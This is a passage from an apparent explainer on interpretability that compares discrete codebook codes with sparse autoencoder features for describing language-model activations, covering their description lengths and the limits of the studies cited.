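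These tests also favour codes because the researchers trained VQLC on text from each task but used ready-made, general-purpose SAEs. They also took activations from the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its answer, so the codes are even more likely to reflect the label than those from RoBERTa's layer 8. However, the codes do divide labels into narrower topics, with separate codes for baseball and football within sports news.

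### What each description keeps and loses

A code identifies the typical activation that a word's own activation most resembles. Codes are therefore easy to count and to illustrate with word clouds, and for tasks with a few labels they often capture what the answer depends on. They lose differences of degree and don't separate features that occur together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves differences of degree and separates those features, and a researcher can change one feature while leaving the others alone. But its description is longer and has no clear line between a feature that is present and one that is absent.

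Specifying one of 400 codes takes about 8.6 bits, while specifying ten of 24,576 features takes about 124 bits, before including their strengths. A fair comparison would hold the number of bits constant, for example by testing a codebook against a TopK SAE that has 400 features, with only one active at a time and its strength rounded to a few levels. None of these studies made that comparison. Their results support the claim that codes compactly summarise what a model uses in a particular classification task, but don't show that codes describe a language model better in general.

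*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* suggests mixing binary and continuous features, since some concepts suit one form and some the other. For example, a binary feature could represent the name of a month, while a continuous feature could represent how strong praise is.
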